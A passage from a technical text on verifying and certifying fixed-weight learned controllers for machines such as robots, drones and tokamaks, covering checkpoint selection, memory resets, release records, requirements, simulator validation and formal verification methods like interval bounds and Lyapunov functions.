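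Picking the checkpoint with the best test score is sensible, but that score is too optimistic. If 20 checkpoints all fail in 5% of cases and each is tested on its own 100 simulated runs, a checkpoint will fail five times on average. The best of the 20 will fail at most twice about 92% of the time, and at most once about half of the time. A team that reports the best score would then claim a failure rate of 1% or 2% when the true rate is 5%. Testing more checkpoints tends to improve the best score even if the controllers are no better.

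After choosing a checkpoint, the team therefore needs test cases that played no part in the choice. These cases gradually lose their independence if the engineers retrain after each failure and run the same cases again until a version passes. The final test has then become another round of selection. The team needs new cases for each attempt, or at least an honest count of the attempts.

A checkpoint includes averages as well as weights, and both must come from the same training step, because weights from step one million and averages from step two million form a combination that never ran in training.

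### Fixed weights, changing responses

The input filter in the table gave the example controller a memory of one measurement. Some learned policies have much larger memories and use them to adapt to the plant. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, rapid motor adaptation, for a four-legged robot. In simulation, the training program has access to the friction, the payload, the strength of each motor and other conditions, 17 numbers in all. One network compresses them into eight numbers, and a walking policy learns to use these and the measurements from the robot's joints.

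The 17 numbers are unknown on the real robot, so a second network, the adaptation module, learns in simulation to estimate the eight compressed values from the last half second of states and commands (50 of each). For instance, if the legs move less than commanded, the load may be heavier. During operation, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the walking policy issues commands 100 times a second. The weights of both networks stay constant during operation.

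When the robot stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the estimates plotted by Kumar and colleagues changed, and they stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The same joint angles could therefore lead to different commands before and after the slip. In simulated tests, the adaptation module raised the robot's success rate from 52.1% to 73.5%.

Later policies retain memory for longer. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one walking policy on randomly generated simulated robots and let it keep its memory from one attempt to the next. On a two-legged machine without ankle motors, it fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third. In simulation, a similar robot covered 0.87 of the distance to its goal with an empty memory and 0.96 after five seconds of practice. Because the same weights can score differently depending on the memory, a test report has to state what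 the controller's memory contained at the start. An assessor would also have to ask whether early failures are acceptable, which they may be for a small laboratory robot but hardly for an industrial press.

The drone policy by Eschmann and colleagues is far smaller, with 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers. It flew ten different real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. Nobody had trained the policy to estimate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, but a linear formula could accurately predict a simulated drone's ratio from the 16 numbers, so the memory had come to hold a rough description of the plant.

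The same idea has spread to robot arms. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a manipulation policy that bases each command on a window of recent observations and actions from the same task, with no parameter updates. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and identifies three places where a policy with fixed weights can store what it learns while operating: examples that a person supplies, an internal state that the network updates, and an archive of past episodes from which the policy retrieves similar ones.

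Huang and colleagues also describe systems that revise their own control programs or retrieval rules after feedback and keep the revisions, without changing any weights. Such a system may pass a check for constant weights, but an assessor should treat it like a learning controller because pre-release evidence rarely covers every program it might write. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes robots that write temporary weights during operation and discard them afterwards. Their controllers do not meet the definition of a fixed controller, even though the original weights return.

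### Verifying measurement and memory together

When a controller has memory, engineers have to verify the function

(y, m) → (u, m'),

where y is the measurement, m the memory, u the command and m' the new memory. The closed loop then has the state (x, m), and a requirement has to hold for every combination that can occur.

The filtered example machine shows what can go wrong. Its controller computes u = −(x + m)/2 and then stores x as the new memory, so the loop is

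x' = 0.85x − 0.35m, with m' = x.

Suppose the deviation x is 1 and the memory m is still −1 from an earlier run. Both values are within the safety limit, but the command is 0 and the deviation rises to 1.2. A test that starts with an appropriate memory value would not reveal this problem.

Resetting the memory m to equal x at every start prevents the controller from starting with the bad combination of the two. A deviation of 1 then goes to 0.5, 0.075, −0.11, −0.12 and −0.06, and dies away. The engineers have to examine only starting pairs in which m equals x, provided that the reset takes place and no disturbance produces the bad combination later.

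Bounding the memory gives a stronger guarantee. If the controller limits m to between −0.4 and 0.4, any deviation within the safety limit is followed by one of at most 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.99, whatever the memory contains. A leftover value or a missed reset can then no longer push the deviation past the limit in the absence of other disturbances. Because the bound changes the commands, it has to be in place before anyone chooses and tests the controller.

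The calculation is much harder for real policies. The adaptation module by Kumar and colleagues reads 30 state values and 12 commands from each of 50 steps, or 2,100 numbers. Each number has a known physical range, but most combinations never occur, and a proof that has to cover them may fail for a good controller. A compact memory like the drone policy's has fewer numbers, but they have no obvious physical meaning.

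The type of memory also determines how long a bad measurement can do harm. In a window of 50 steps at 100 steps a second, a faulty reading is gone after half a second, though its effect on the machine may last longer. If the network instead keeps updating an internal state, there is no fixed time limit on the reading's influence. Even a store of limited length can carry information from before its oldest entry, because its entries may summarise earlier ones. Liu and colleagues limit the stored history on the running robot, but they calculate that a network of this type with six layers and segments of 128 steps can draw on up to 896 steps, about 18 seconds.

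Resets have a drawback too, since they erase what the controller has inferred about the plant. After Liu and colleagues cut off a robot's lower legs, the policy needed seven or eight seconds to find a way to walk, and a reset would probably make it start over. Eschmann and colleagues reset the drone's memory whenever the policy takes over, and tested this in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second. This is the right kind of test because a reset rule is part of the controller, and engineers have to examine it at the worst moment it can act.

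Tests also need to last as long as the longest time between resets. The drone policy was trained on five-second sequences, but its developers flew it for several minutes at a time, until the battery was empty, and noticed no deterioration. This is encouraging for flights of that length, but it does not show how a factory controller would behave over a month without a reset.

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing one checkpoint with matching, mismatched and absent context. The mismatched case is probably the most informative for a safety assessment. To test it, an engineer could let a robot arm adapt to a heavy load, remove the load, and observe how the controller's next commands move the arm.

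### The release record

Once everything is locked, the team needs a record that lets others identify the controller and check the claims about it. A hash of the weights file would not have changed in any row of the earlier table, so the record has to cover every item on the list:

- the network structure, weights, checkpoint number and operating mode
- input units, order and filters, with the frozen means and variances
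- command limits, lookup tables and the settings of any low-level controller
- the size, starting value, bounds and reset rule of the memory
- the names and versions of all software libraries
- the training code, reward, training data, random seeds, and simulator version and settings
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, the number of candidates, and the test cases set aside for afterwards

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public algorithm computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits, and changing one weight in its last decimal place gives a different string. The team can hash each file, list the hashes in one document and hash that document to get a single identifier for the release. It should sign the list or store it away from the machine, since a person who can replace the weights could also replace a hash stored beside them. Hashing also gives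 manufacturers a practical way to meet the Machinery Regulation's duty to identify safety software. The memory's contents change, so they cannot have a fixed hash, and the record states the memory's starting value and reset rule instead.

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version adapted to the machine's hardware. The record needs a hash of each model and a description of the conversion, so that an assessor can tell which model a piece of evidence concerns.

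An assessor with the record and the files should be able to recompute the hashes. Starting the controller from the stated memory and feeding it a recorded sequence of measurements should then reproduce the recorded commands, within a stated tolerance for rounding. Repeating the simulated tests with the same simulator version and seeds should give the same results. Changing only the seeds would also show whether the scores depend on them.

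Repeating the training is a weaker check. Eschmann and colleagues report that training runs with the same seed give identical results only on the same computer. Their method takes about 36 hours on a consumer laptop, so an assessor could realistically repeat it, whereas Liu and colleagues describe training their policy as highly resource-intensive. Approval does not require the assessor to reproduce the weights, because the evidence concerns the released weights, however they were produced. The training record matters more when investigators look for the cause of a fault, or when the manufacturer trains a replacement and has to explain what it changed.

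## Stating the requirements, the operating range and the model of the machine

An assessor can identify the controller from the release record, but also needs to know what it must achieve, under which conditions and on what machine. Engineers have to write this down separately, because the weights contain no requirements and the training reward is a poor substitute for them.

### Why a reward is not a requirement

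A reward scores behaviour so that the training program can improve it, whereas a requirement separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Because training adds up the rewards, good behaviour most of the time can outweigh a violation. Suppose the reward at each step for the example machine is minus the square of the deviation. A policy that keeps the deviation at 0.3 for 1,000 steps stays within the safety limit of 1 and scores −90. Another policy exceeds the limit for one step, with a deviation of 1.1, but scores much better, at −1.21, because it keeps the deviation at zero the rest of the time.

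Something similar happened in research on tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained policies to control the plasma's shape in a simulator of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. When they left out one component of the training method, the average reward stayed at about 0.41, but the average shape error rose from 4.0 to 4.8 cm and the length of the simulated runs began to vary widely. They interpret this variation as a sign of frequent early terminations. A run ended early when the shape error had grown by more than 8 cm, so the average reward did not reflect real failures.

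A reward can also ignore most of what happens during a run. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to hold the plasma at the right height with the reward

r_t = |Z_{t−1}| − |Z_t|,

where Z is the distance from the target height. When the training program adds these terms up, they cancel and leave |Z_0| − |Z_T|. Apart from the discount on later rewards and a rule that ended a run at an error of 5 cm, the total depends only on the first and last positions. This works well for training, since every movement towards the target earns something, but it sets no standard for the time in between.

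### Requirements that an assessor can check

A checkable requirement states the starting conditions, a bound and a time. For the example machine, a limit that the deviation must never cross is

|x_t| ≤ 1 for all t ≥ 0, from every start with |x_0| ≤ 1.

Settling within a given time could be

|x_t| ≤ 0.05 for all t ≥ 5, from the same starts.

For recovery, suppose the machine has settled, so that |x_s| ≤ 0.05, and a single push then adds up to 0.6 to the next deviation. The requirement could be

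|x_t| ≤ 0.05 for all t ≥ s + 5.

The loop x' = 0.5x meets all three requirements. Starting from 1, the deviation falls to 0.031 in five steps. After the push, the deviation is at most 0.625, and by step s + 5 it is at most 0.039.

Engineers who write a requirement as a formula have to make choices that a phrase like "settles quickly" leaves open. Xing and colleagues define the settling time as the first moment, from 10 milliseconds onwards, after which the error stays within 5 mm for 20 milliseconds. In a simulated test with a moving target, their learned policy settled at 10 milliseconds, the earliest result the formula allows. A conventional PID controller, which computes its command from the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, took 77 milliseconds. But the learned policy did about twice as badly as the PID controller on a measure that adds up the error over the whole test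 and gives later errors more weight. A policy can meet this settling requirement and drift away from the target 20 milliseconds later, so engineers who need accuracy for longer have to require it explicitly.

### The operating range as a set of intervals

The requirements only have to hold within the operating range, which engineers can write as an interval for each condition that affects the closed loop. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for a similar idea. A range for the example machine might look like this, with invented numbers:

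| Condition | Interval | Effect in the model | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0 to 20 kg | Growth factor from 1.15 to 1.2 | Customer's specification |
| Temperature | −10 to 50 °C | Actuator gain varies by 3% | Tests in a climate chamber |
| Sensor error | −0.01 to 0.01 | The policy receives x plus the error | Calibration records |
| Delay | 0 to 1 step | The command responds to an older measurement | Timing measurements |
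| Wear over ten years | 0 to 70% loss of gain | Actuator gain from 0.7 down to 0.21 | Endurance tests |

Some operating conditions are discrete choices and can't be stated as intervals. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) gives ranges for the plasma's temperature and purity, but also restricts each controller to one wiring arrangement of the magnetic coils. The operating range must also include what operators may request. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, a 2026 paper on planning experiments for the EAST tokamak, uses a learned controller's test statistics to show designers which targets the controller can reach.

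Intervals that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the actuator gain is b, the loop of the example machine is

x' = (1.2 − b)x,

so the deviation shrinks only if b is between 0.2 and 2.2. With a delay of one step, the command responds to the previous deviation, and the upper limit falls to 1. An actuator with a gain of 1.5 therefore works well without the delay, and a gain of 0.7 still works with it, but a gain of 1.5 and the delay together make the deviation grow. An assessor who varied one condition at a time would miss this.

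### How much wear the requirement covers

The next table shows results for the same policy as the actuator wears out, with no delay. The last column gives the largest push that can occur at every step without the deviation going beyond 1.

| Actuator gain | Closed loop | Steps from 1 to below 0.05 | Largest repeated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (new) | 0.5x | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 (43% loss) | 0.8x | 14 | 0.2 |
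| 0.21 (70% loss) | 0.99x | 299 | 0.01 |
| 0.19 (73% loss) | 1.01x | Never | None |

At a 70% loss, the machine still meets the requirement never to cross the limit if nothing disturbs it, but it stops meeting the five-step settling requirement at a loss of about 7%. The acceptable amount of wear therefore depends on the requirement.

If the requirement excludes wear, the evidence only has to cover a new machine, and a good measurement of one gain may be enough. If it covers a 70% loss, engineers have to show that the limit holds for every gain between 0.21 and 0.7, and they need endurance data showing that the gain stays above 0.21 for ten years. They also have to allow a much longer settling time or use a different policy. For this simple loop they can check just the two ends of the interval, because the factor 1.2 − b changes steadily between them. With a larger network and a nonlinear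 plant, the worst gain may lie between the ends, so they need a proof that covers the whole interval.

The manufacturer could also require owners to replace the actuator once its gain falls below 0.66. Five-step settling would then hold throughout the machine's life, but the evidence would depend on someone measuring the gain regularly.

### The model of the plant as a premise

All these numbers are based on a growth factor of 1.2. If the factor is actually 1.25, a gain of 0.21 gives x' = 1.04x, and the machine drifts out of control. Most evidence about a fixed controller depends on the model in the same way. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, warns that a simulator inevitably differs from the physical device and that a policy trained in the simulator can be destructive on the device.

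The best-known example of such a policy working on a complex machine is a tokamak controller. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained it entirely in simulation for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A single network replaced the several separately designed controllers that operators there normally use. It read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, whose weights did not change on the real device.

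The simulator calculated the balance of forces in the plasma but not how heat and current spread through it. Degrave and colleagues instead described the pressure and current with a few parameters and varied these, along with the plasma's electrical resistance, between simulated runs, using ranges from earlier experiments. They also modelled the delay and noise of the sensors, and the delay and voltage offset of the power supplies.

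They knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some regions, so they used "learned-region avoidance" to teach the policy to stay away from them. They either used the reward to make a region unattractive or stopped the run on entry and applied a large penalty. They used the same method for a fault in the real power supplies, which could get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. After training with a penalty on currents near zero, the policy raised the voltage during these changes and avoided the fault.

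A controller that avoids a region in simulation may not keep the real plasma out of it. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers may not prevent disruptions, which are sudden losses of plasma control. For any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. Engineers could also state the avoided region as a separate requirement, such as a maximum coil current, and check recordings from the machine against it.

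On TCV, the policy changed the plasma's current, height and shape in sequence. Degrave and colleagues considered errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm a reasonable target. The measured root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. They trained separate policies for more difficult tasks. In three of these experiments the shape error was between 1.3 and 1.6 cm, and in another the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

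These results show that the transfer worked, but they do not establish a maximum error, because a root-mean-square error of 0.75 cm is compatible with brief errors above 2 cm. Nobody can measure the plasma's boundary directly, so Degrave and colleagues calculated it from magnetic measurements with software that is typically accurate to about 1 cm. They had used the same software to set the starting conditions for training, so a systematic error in it could affect both the training and the assessment.

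### Validating a simulator against measurements

To validate a simulator, engineers give it the inputs of a real run and compare its outputs with the recorded measurements. *Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov Equilibrium Solver at DIII-D* (Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of the simulator in which Subbotin and colleagues later trained their controllers. Clark's team replayed the recorded coil currents from five experiments with different plasma shapes and compared the results with the measured magnetic signals, with reconstructions of the plasma and with a second simulator. The errors in magnetic flux at the plasma's boundary were between 0.031 and 0.15 webers, and for four of the five shapes they were smaller than the second simulator's.

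The comparison doesn't show how accurately the simulator predicts two things that matter for control: the plasma's behaviour at high pressure, and the unstable vertical motion that a controller may have to counteract. Clark and colleagues chose experiments with low plasma pressure because errors in modelling heat transport have a larger effect at high pressure. They also added an artificial correction that kept the simulated plasma from drifting up or down.

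Xing and colleagues tested that motion more directly by running the simulator in a closed loop with the real machine's PID controller. In one of two cases, the simulated plasma made large excursions or escaped control, although the real plasma had only oscillated. The agreement improved after they added realistic noise and multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 in this case and 2.6 in the other. These are large corrections, and because Xing and colleagues fitted them to the same recordings, the improved agreement is weak evidence. A stronger test would fix the correction first and then predict a recording that was not used to choose it.

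Results on the real machines have been good overall, though some differed from the simulations. Xing and colleagues ran their frozen policy in more than ten experiments. In seven representative ones, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to the PID controller's, with less actuator effort. Sorokin and colleagues tested one policy in two simulators and on DIII-D. In one experiment, the average shape error was smaller on the machine (3.4 cm) than in either simulator, but the X-point, where the magnetic boundary of the plasma crosses itself, was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 cm in the simulators.

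Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may have a systematic offset. The conventional control system corrects for it, but the learned policy uses the raw readings. Comparing two simulators cannot reveal such an offset if neither contains it.

As of October 2026, learned magnetic control has worked on several research tokamaks, but usually for seconds or less at a time. Subbotin and colleagues extended one test to three seconds, and Xing and colleagues' policy took control for 200 milliseconds in the experiment they describe in most detail. Tests this short provide no evidence about wear over a machine's life.

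### From model error to an uncertainty interval

A validation report often ends with a table of errors, but an assessor needs an interval that contains the true value. Suppose engineers know the growth factor of the example machine exactly and want to measure the gain b. They start at a measured deviation of 0.5, the controller sends −0.5, and the next measurement is 0.26. This gives

b = (1.2 · 0.5 − 0.26) / 0.5 = 0.68.

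If each measurement can be wrong by 0.01, the true b lies between 0.636 and 0.724. A trial from 0.9 that ends at 0.46 gives a narrower interval, 0.664 to 0.713, because the same sensor error affects the estimate less when the command is larger. The true b must lie in both intervals, so the engineers can keep the overlap. If the intervals from two trials did not overlap, either the model or the assumed sensor error would be wrong.

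The interval shows that the earlier claim about wear was too optimistic. A 70% loss from a gain of 0.664 leaves 0.199, which is below 0.2, so the deviation would slowly grow. The engineers need a more accurate measurement, a smaller allowance for wear or a stronger policy.

Some errors don't come from a wrong value of b, for instance because the real machine has friction that the model omits. Engineers can add a term w for everything the model fails to explain:

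x' = 1.2x + bu + w, with |w| ≤ W.

Engineers might set W to the largest unexplained difference in 500 independent trials under operating conditions. They could then be 95% confident that no more than 0.6% of future steps will exceed it. At 100 steps a second, that could still mean a larger difference about every two seconds. They therefore need to set W higher, and they should justify the margin with physical reasons as well as data.

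### What randomised training adds

Degrave and colleagues did not give the policy the plasma parameters that the simulator used in each run, so it had to learn one response that worked for all of them. This method, called domain randomisation, can make a policy tolerate much more variation. If a training program for the example machine picked a gain between 0.21 and 0.7 for each run, the policy u = −2x would score better on average than u = −x. Its closed loop would range from 0.78x to −0.2x, so a worn actuator would no longer bring the machine close to instability.

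The benefit of randomising the gain may not extend to conditions that stayed constant in training. With a delay of one step, u = −2x works only for gains below 0.5, so a machine with a new actuator would become unstable, whereas the original policy tolerates that delay. Randomising the gain but not the delay has made the controller more robust to wear but less robust to delay.

Even inside the randomised range, training covers a limited number of cases and optimises the average result. Sorokin and colleagues trained their policy to move between 120 plasma shapes, but training included only about 4,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs of starting and target shapes. The policy may handle the rest equally well, but its training doesn't prove this.

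The conditions sampled in training may also differ from what the designers intended. Subbotin and colleagues started each simulated run at a random temperature so that their first controllers would cope with different amounts of heating. But the plasma cooled during every run, so those controllers trained mostly on conditions without external heating. On DIII-D, the controllers' errors in shape and position grew as the plasma pressure rose. For later controllers, the simulator held the temperature and density profiles constant within each run, and the errors no longer grew with pressure in the cases they tested.

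Too much randomisation can make a policy worse. Sorokin and colleagues randomly disabled sensors during training and then tested the policies with 33 of 114 magnetic sensors missing, as on the real machine. The policy trained with 10% of sensors missing had an average shape error of 5.4 cm, compared with 4.1 cm at 30%. At 50% the average error fell to 3.9 cm, but the policy lost the required type of plasma boundary for some shapes. A policy trained only for the sensors that were actually missing achieved 3.4 cm, so making policies tolerate other sensor failures reduced their accuracy somewhat.

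### Showing that data represent the operating range

Once engineers have set the range, they must show that their training and test data cover it. EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project partly to find methods for this. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project. They looked in particular at whether data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole operating range, and representative, meaning that they reflect how often different conditions occur in it. For the example machine, recordings from new actuators could represent the first year of service well and still be incomplete for a ten-year life.

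*MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, says that the project identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and that none of the methods it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods helped to organise an assessment, but their results were "fuzzy" and experts had to analyse them carefully. Experiments with tables of numbers and with images gave usable results, but those with numerical representations of speech did not.

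Galibert and colleagues recommend using both the operating range and the trained model to decide which data to collect. Developers can use the range to plan the collection in advance, then add more data where the model makes errors. If they use test failures to decide what to add, they need new test data afterwards, for the same reason as when they choose between checkpoints.

MLEAP's three applications were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in images, and a drone collision avoidance system in which a network had to reproduce existing tables of correct outputs. None involved a policy that learned by trial and error, where the simulator generates the training data. EASA is using the findings in its rulemaking and in its work with the group responsible for ED-324. That group still treats reinforcement learning as a separate task.

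For a policy trained in a simulator, engineers can at least record the conditions of every run and compare them with the stated range. Dividing each of the example machine's five intervals into ten parts gives 100,000 combinations, and the engineers can count how many occurred in the runs. The count would reveal a mistake like the one with the cooling plasma only if they recorded the conditions throughout each run, not just at the start.

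## Proving properties of the fixed controller mathematically

A proof has to cover every state in the operating range, not just the ones engineers tried. For the example machine, it must show that a deviation starting between −1 and 1 stays in that interval. The formula x' = 0.5x makes this obvious, but nobody has such a short formula for a real network, so a verifier, a program that searches for proofs about networks, has to work from the weights. To follow its steps, suppose nobody has noticed that the two-neuron network computes −x.

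Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, treats the fixed weights as constants, so only the measurements range over intervals. For a policy with four measurements and 10,000 weights, it has to cover a four-dimensional space, instead of the 10,004-dimensional space it would have to cover if the weights could change in operation.

### Bounding the next state with intervals

The simplest method passes a whole interval through each operation instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1, the steps are:

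- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x).
- The command u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies between −1 and 1.
- The term 0.7u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2.
- The next deviation, 1.2x + 0.7u, lies between −1.9 and 1.9.

This is a certified bound, meaning that the next deviation provably cannot exceed 1.9. But it is too loose to prove that the machine stays within 1, even though the true range is only ±0.5. It is loose because the calculation adds the largest value of 1.2x, which occurs at x = 1, to the largest value of 0.7u, which occurs at x = −1, and no single state produces both.

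The dependency problem arises when a variable appears several times in a formula and the verification method treats each appearance as independent. The bounds it computes can then depend on how the formula is written. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) evaluated two algebraically equal expressions over the same intervals, for a proof that required the result never to be positive. One expression gave an upper bound of 1.5 and the other gave 0, so only the second proved the property.

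Smaller intervals also reduce the error. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, the left neuron outputs between 0.5 and 1 and the right one outputs 0. The command is therefore between −1 and −0.5, and the next deviation is between 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85. The verifier divides the range from −1 to 1 into equal pieces, and the table shows the worst result over all of them.

| Number of pieces | Bound on the next deviation | Proves the limit of 1? |
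|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.9 | No |
| 2 | ±1.2 | No |
| 4 | ±0.85 | Yes |
| 8 | ±0.675 | Yes |
| True range | ±0.5 | |

The calculation with four pieces covers only one step, but it proves the limit for all time. Every deviation between −1 and 1 leads to one between −0.85 and 0.85, which is again between −1 and 1, so the same result applies to the next step and to every step after it. (All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, which the program on the machine does not have.)

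### Replacing each ReLU with two straight lines

Intervals discard the connection between the command and the deviation that caused it. Linear relaxation keeps part of this connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and r, with l below zero and r above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l),

where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and the relaxation adds no error.

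For the example machine, the next deviation is

x' = 1.2x − 0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x).

An upper bound needs the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x). This gives

x' ≤ 1.2x − 0.7αx + 0.7(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.85 − 0.7α)x + 0.35.

Over the whole interval, the right-hand side is at most 1.2 with α = 0, 0.85 with α = 0.5, and 0.5 with α = 1. The same calculation with the signs reversed gives the lower bounds. Choosing a good slope therefore gives the true range in one pass, without dividing the interval.

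In a larger network, usually no choice of slopes makes the bounds exact, because the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes the lines layer by layer until only the original inputs remain. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of calculating a gradient, which is short enough for the verifier to repeat the procedure many times. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to its search for better slopes.

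### Branch and bound, and its three possible answers

Branch and bound combines these calculations with a systematic division of the operating range. In the procedure that Li and colleagues recommend for control problems, the verifier first tries to disprove the claim by picking many states and moving each one in the direction that brings it closest to a violation. If it finds no violation, it calculates linear bounds for the whole range. If these are too loose to prove the claim, it divides the range in two and calculates new bounds for each part, dropping every part for which the bounds prove the claim.

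When there are several inputs, the verifier must choose which one to divide. It can halve the widest interval, but it usually does better by halving the interval of the input with the largest product of slope and width, because that input contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The "beta" in the name refers to a method that divides by whether individual neurons are on or off, instead of dividing the input range.

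The tool reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For a machine with the stronger actuator, whose gain is 3, the search would find that x = 1 leads to −1.8. This falsifies the claim for that machine, and an engineer can confirm it by calculating one step. The bound of ±1.9 for the normal machine includes values beyond the limit, but no state leads to them, so the result is "unknown" until the verifier divides the range further.

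The verifier stops when it exceeds a time limit, which is 360 seconds by default for bound calculations. An unknown result can then mean that the controller is unsafe, that the bounds are too loose or that the computer needed more time. Engineers can't release a controller on that result, but they shouldn't report it as a fault either. Repeating the calculation with a longer limit or a narrower operating range may settle the question without changing the weights.

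### Reachable sets over many steps

Some requirements concern a specific number of steps. The example machine must be within 0.05 of its set point five steps after any permitted start. A verifier can check this by computing a reachable set for each step. It encloses all possible next states in an interval, then uses that interval as the starting range for the following step.

The errors compound with each step. If the verifier divides each interval into four pieces, each interval is 0.85 times as wide as the last, so the bound after five steps is 0.44, although the true maximum is 0.031. At that rate, the verifier would need 19 steps to prove that the deviation falls below 0.05. To prove it for five steps, it has to divide each interval into 30 pieces, because 28 still give a bound slightly above 0.05. Linear relaxation with a slope of 1 doesn't need to divide the intervals here, because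 each of its steps is exact.

With two or more state variables, errors can accumulate even if the bounds on the network are perfect. Consider the filtered controller from the section on locking, which responds to the average of the present measurement x and the previous one, m. The loop is

x' = 0.85x − 0.35m, with m' = x.

Suppose x and m both start anywhere between −1 and 1, and the verifier describes each reachable set by one interval for x and one for m. Its bounds on x for the next three steps are 1.2, 1.37 and 1.58, and they keep growing, while the true maxima are 1.2, 0.67 and 0.15. The later bounds are too large because x and m depend on each other after the first step, but the two intervals allow every combination of their values, including many that the machine cannot reach. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

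*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured the effect on a simulated rover. The rover's network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and its task was to avoid one circular obstacle. The paper compared NNV, a widely used tool that passes sets from step to step, with its own method, which works on a grid. The set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the new method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the new method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor. Lin, Pinto and Bansal were testing their own method, but wrapping would be expected to make the ratio grow with time, as it did.

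Engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead there. If disturbances affect the machine, engineers can prove that it avoids danger only by excluding every starting state from which it may reach an unsafe state. To prove that it reaches its goal, they need starting states from which it must arrive, whatever the disturbances do.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine forward and backward calculation. For a simplified car model, they calculated 47 steps forwards from the starting states and three steps backwards from the goal or the unsafe states, then compared the resulting sets. Forward calculation alone took between 1,158 and 2,928 seconds, depending on the size of the network. The combined method took between 260 and 409 seconds for each of the two requirements. For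 a simple cart, though, the combined method was slower than forward calculation alone, because the backward steps took more time than they saved.

### Lyapunov functions

A reachable set covers only as many steps as the verifier calculates, unless one of the sets fits inside an earlier one. A Lyapunov function can prove that the machine settles without following it step by step. It assigns each state a number, often compared to energy, that is zero at the set point and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the next state, the condition in Li and colleagues' tutorial is

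V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ above zero, at every state in a region that the machine cannot leave. For the example machine, V(x) = x² works with κ = 0.75, because V(0.5x) = 0.25x². V falls to a quarter at each step, so after five steps it is at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. The deviation is then at most 0.031, which proves the settling requirement.

The verifier combines the plant, the policy and V in one formula and checks whether the inequality holds everywhere. It works on boxes, meaning one interval for each state variable, but the region where V falls is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore have it prove the following for every x in a box B:

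either V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The number ρ sets the boundary of the region where the engineers want the guarantee to hold. States outside this region satisfy the second alternative automatically. From a state inside it, the system has to move to a state with a lower value of V without leaving the box, so it stays in the region and the condition applies again at the next step.

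This check becomes difficult close to the set point, because V(x) and V(g(x)) both approach zero and even a small error in the bounds exceeds the difference between the two values. With plain intervals, the example machine needs 14 pieces on each side of zero to prove that V falls for all deviations from 0.01 to 1. Each further factor of ten towards zero takes about seven more pieces, so the verifier would never finish. Engineers can either allow a tiny tolerance, or leave out a small neighbourhood of the set point and prove separately that the machine stays there once it enters. For the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, the earlier calculation with four pieces gives a bound of 0.0085, which is small enough to prove that the machine stays inside.

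Anyone can check a Lyapunov function, but no general recipe finds one. A bad choice can make a stable machine look unstable. For the filtered controller, V = x² + m² seems natural, but from x = 1 and m = 0 it rises from 1 to 1.72 in one step. A verifier would correctly report this condition as falsified. Yet the function

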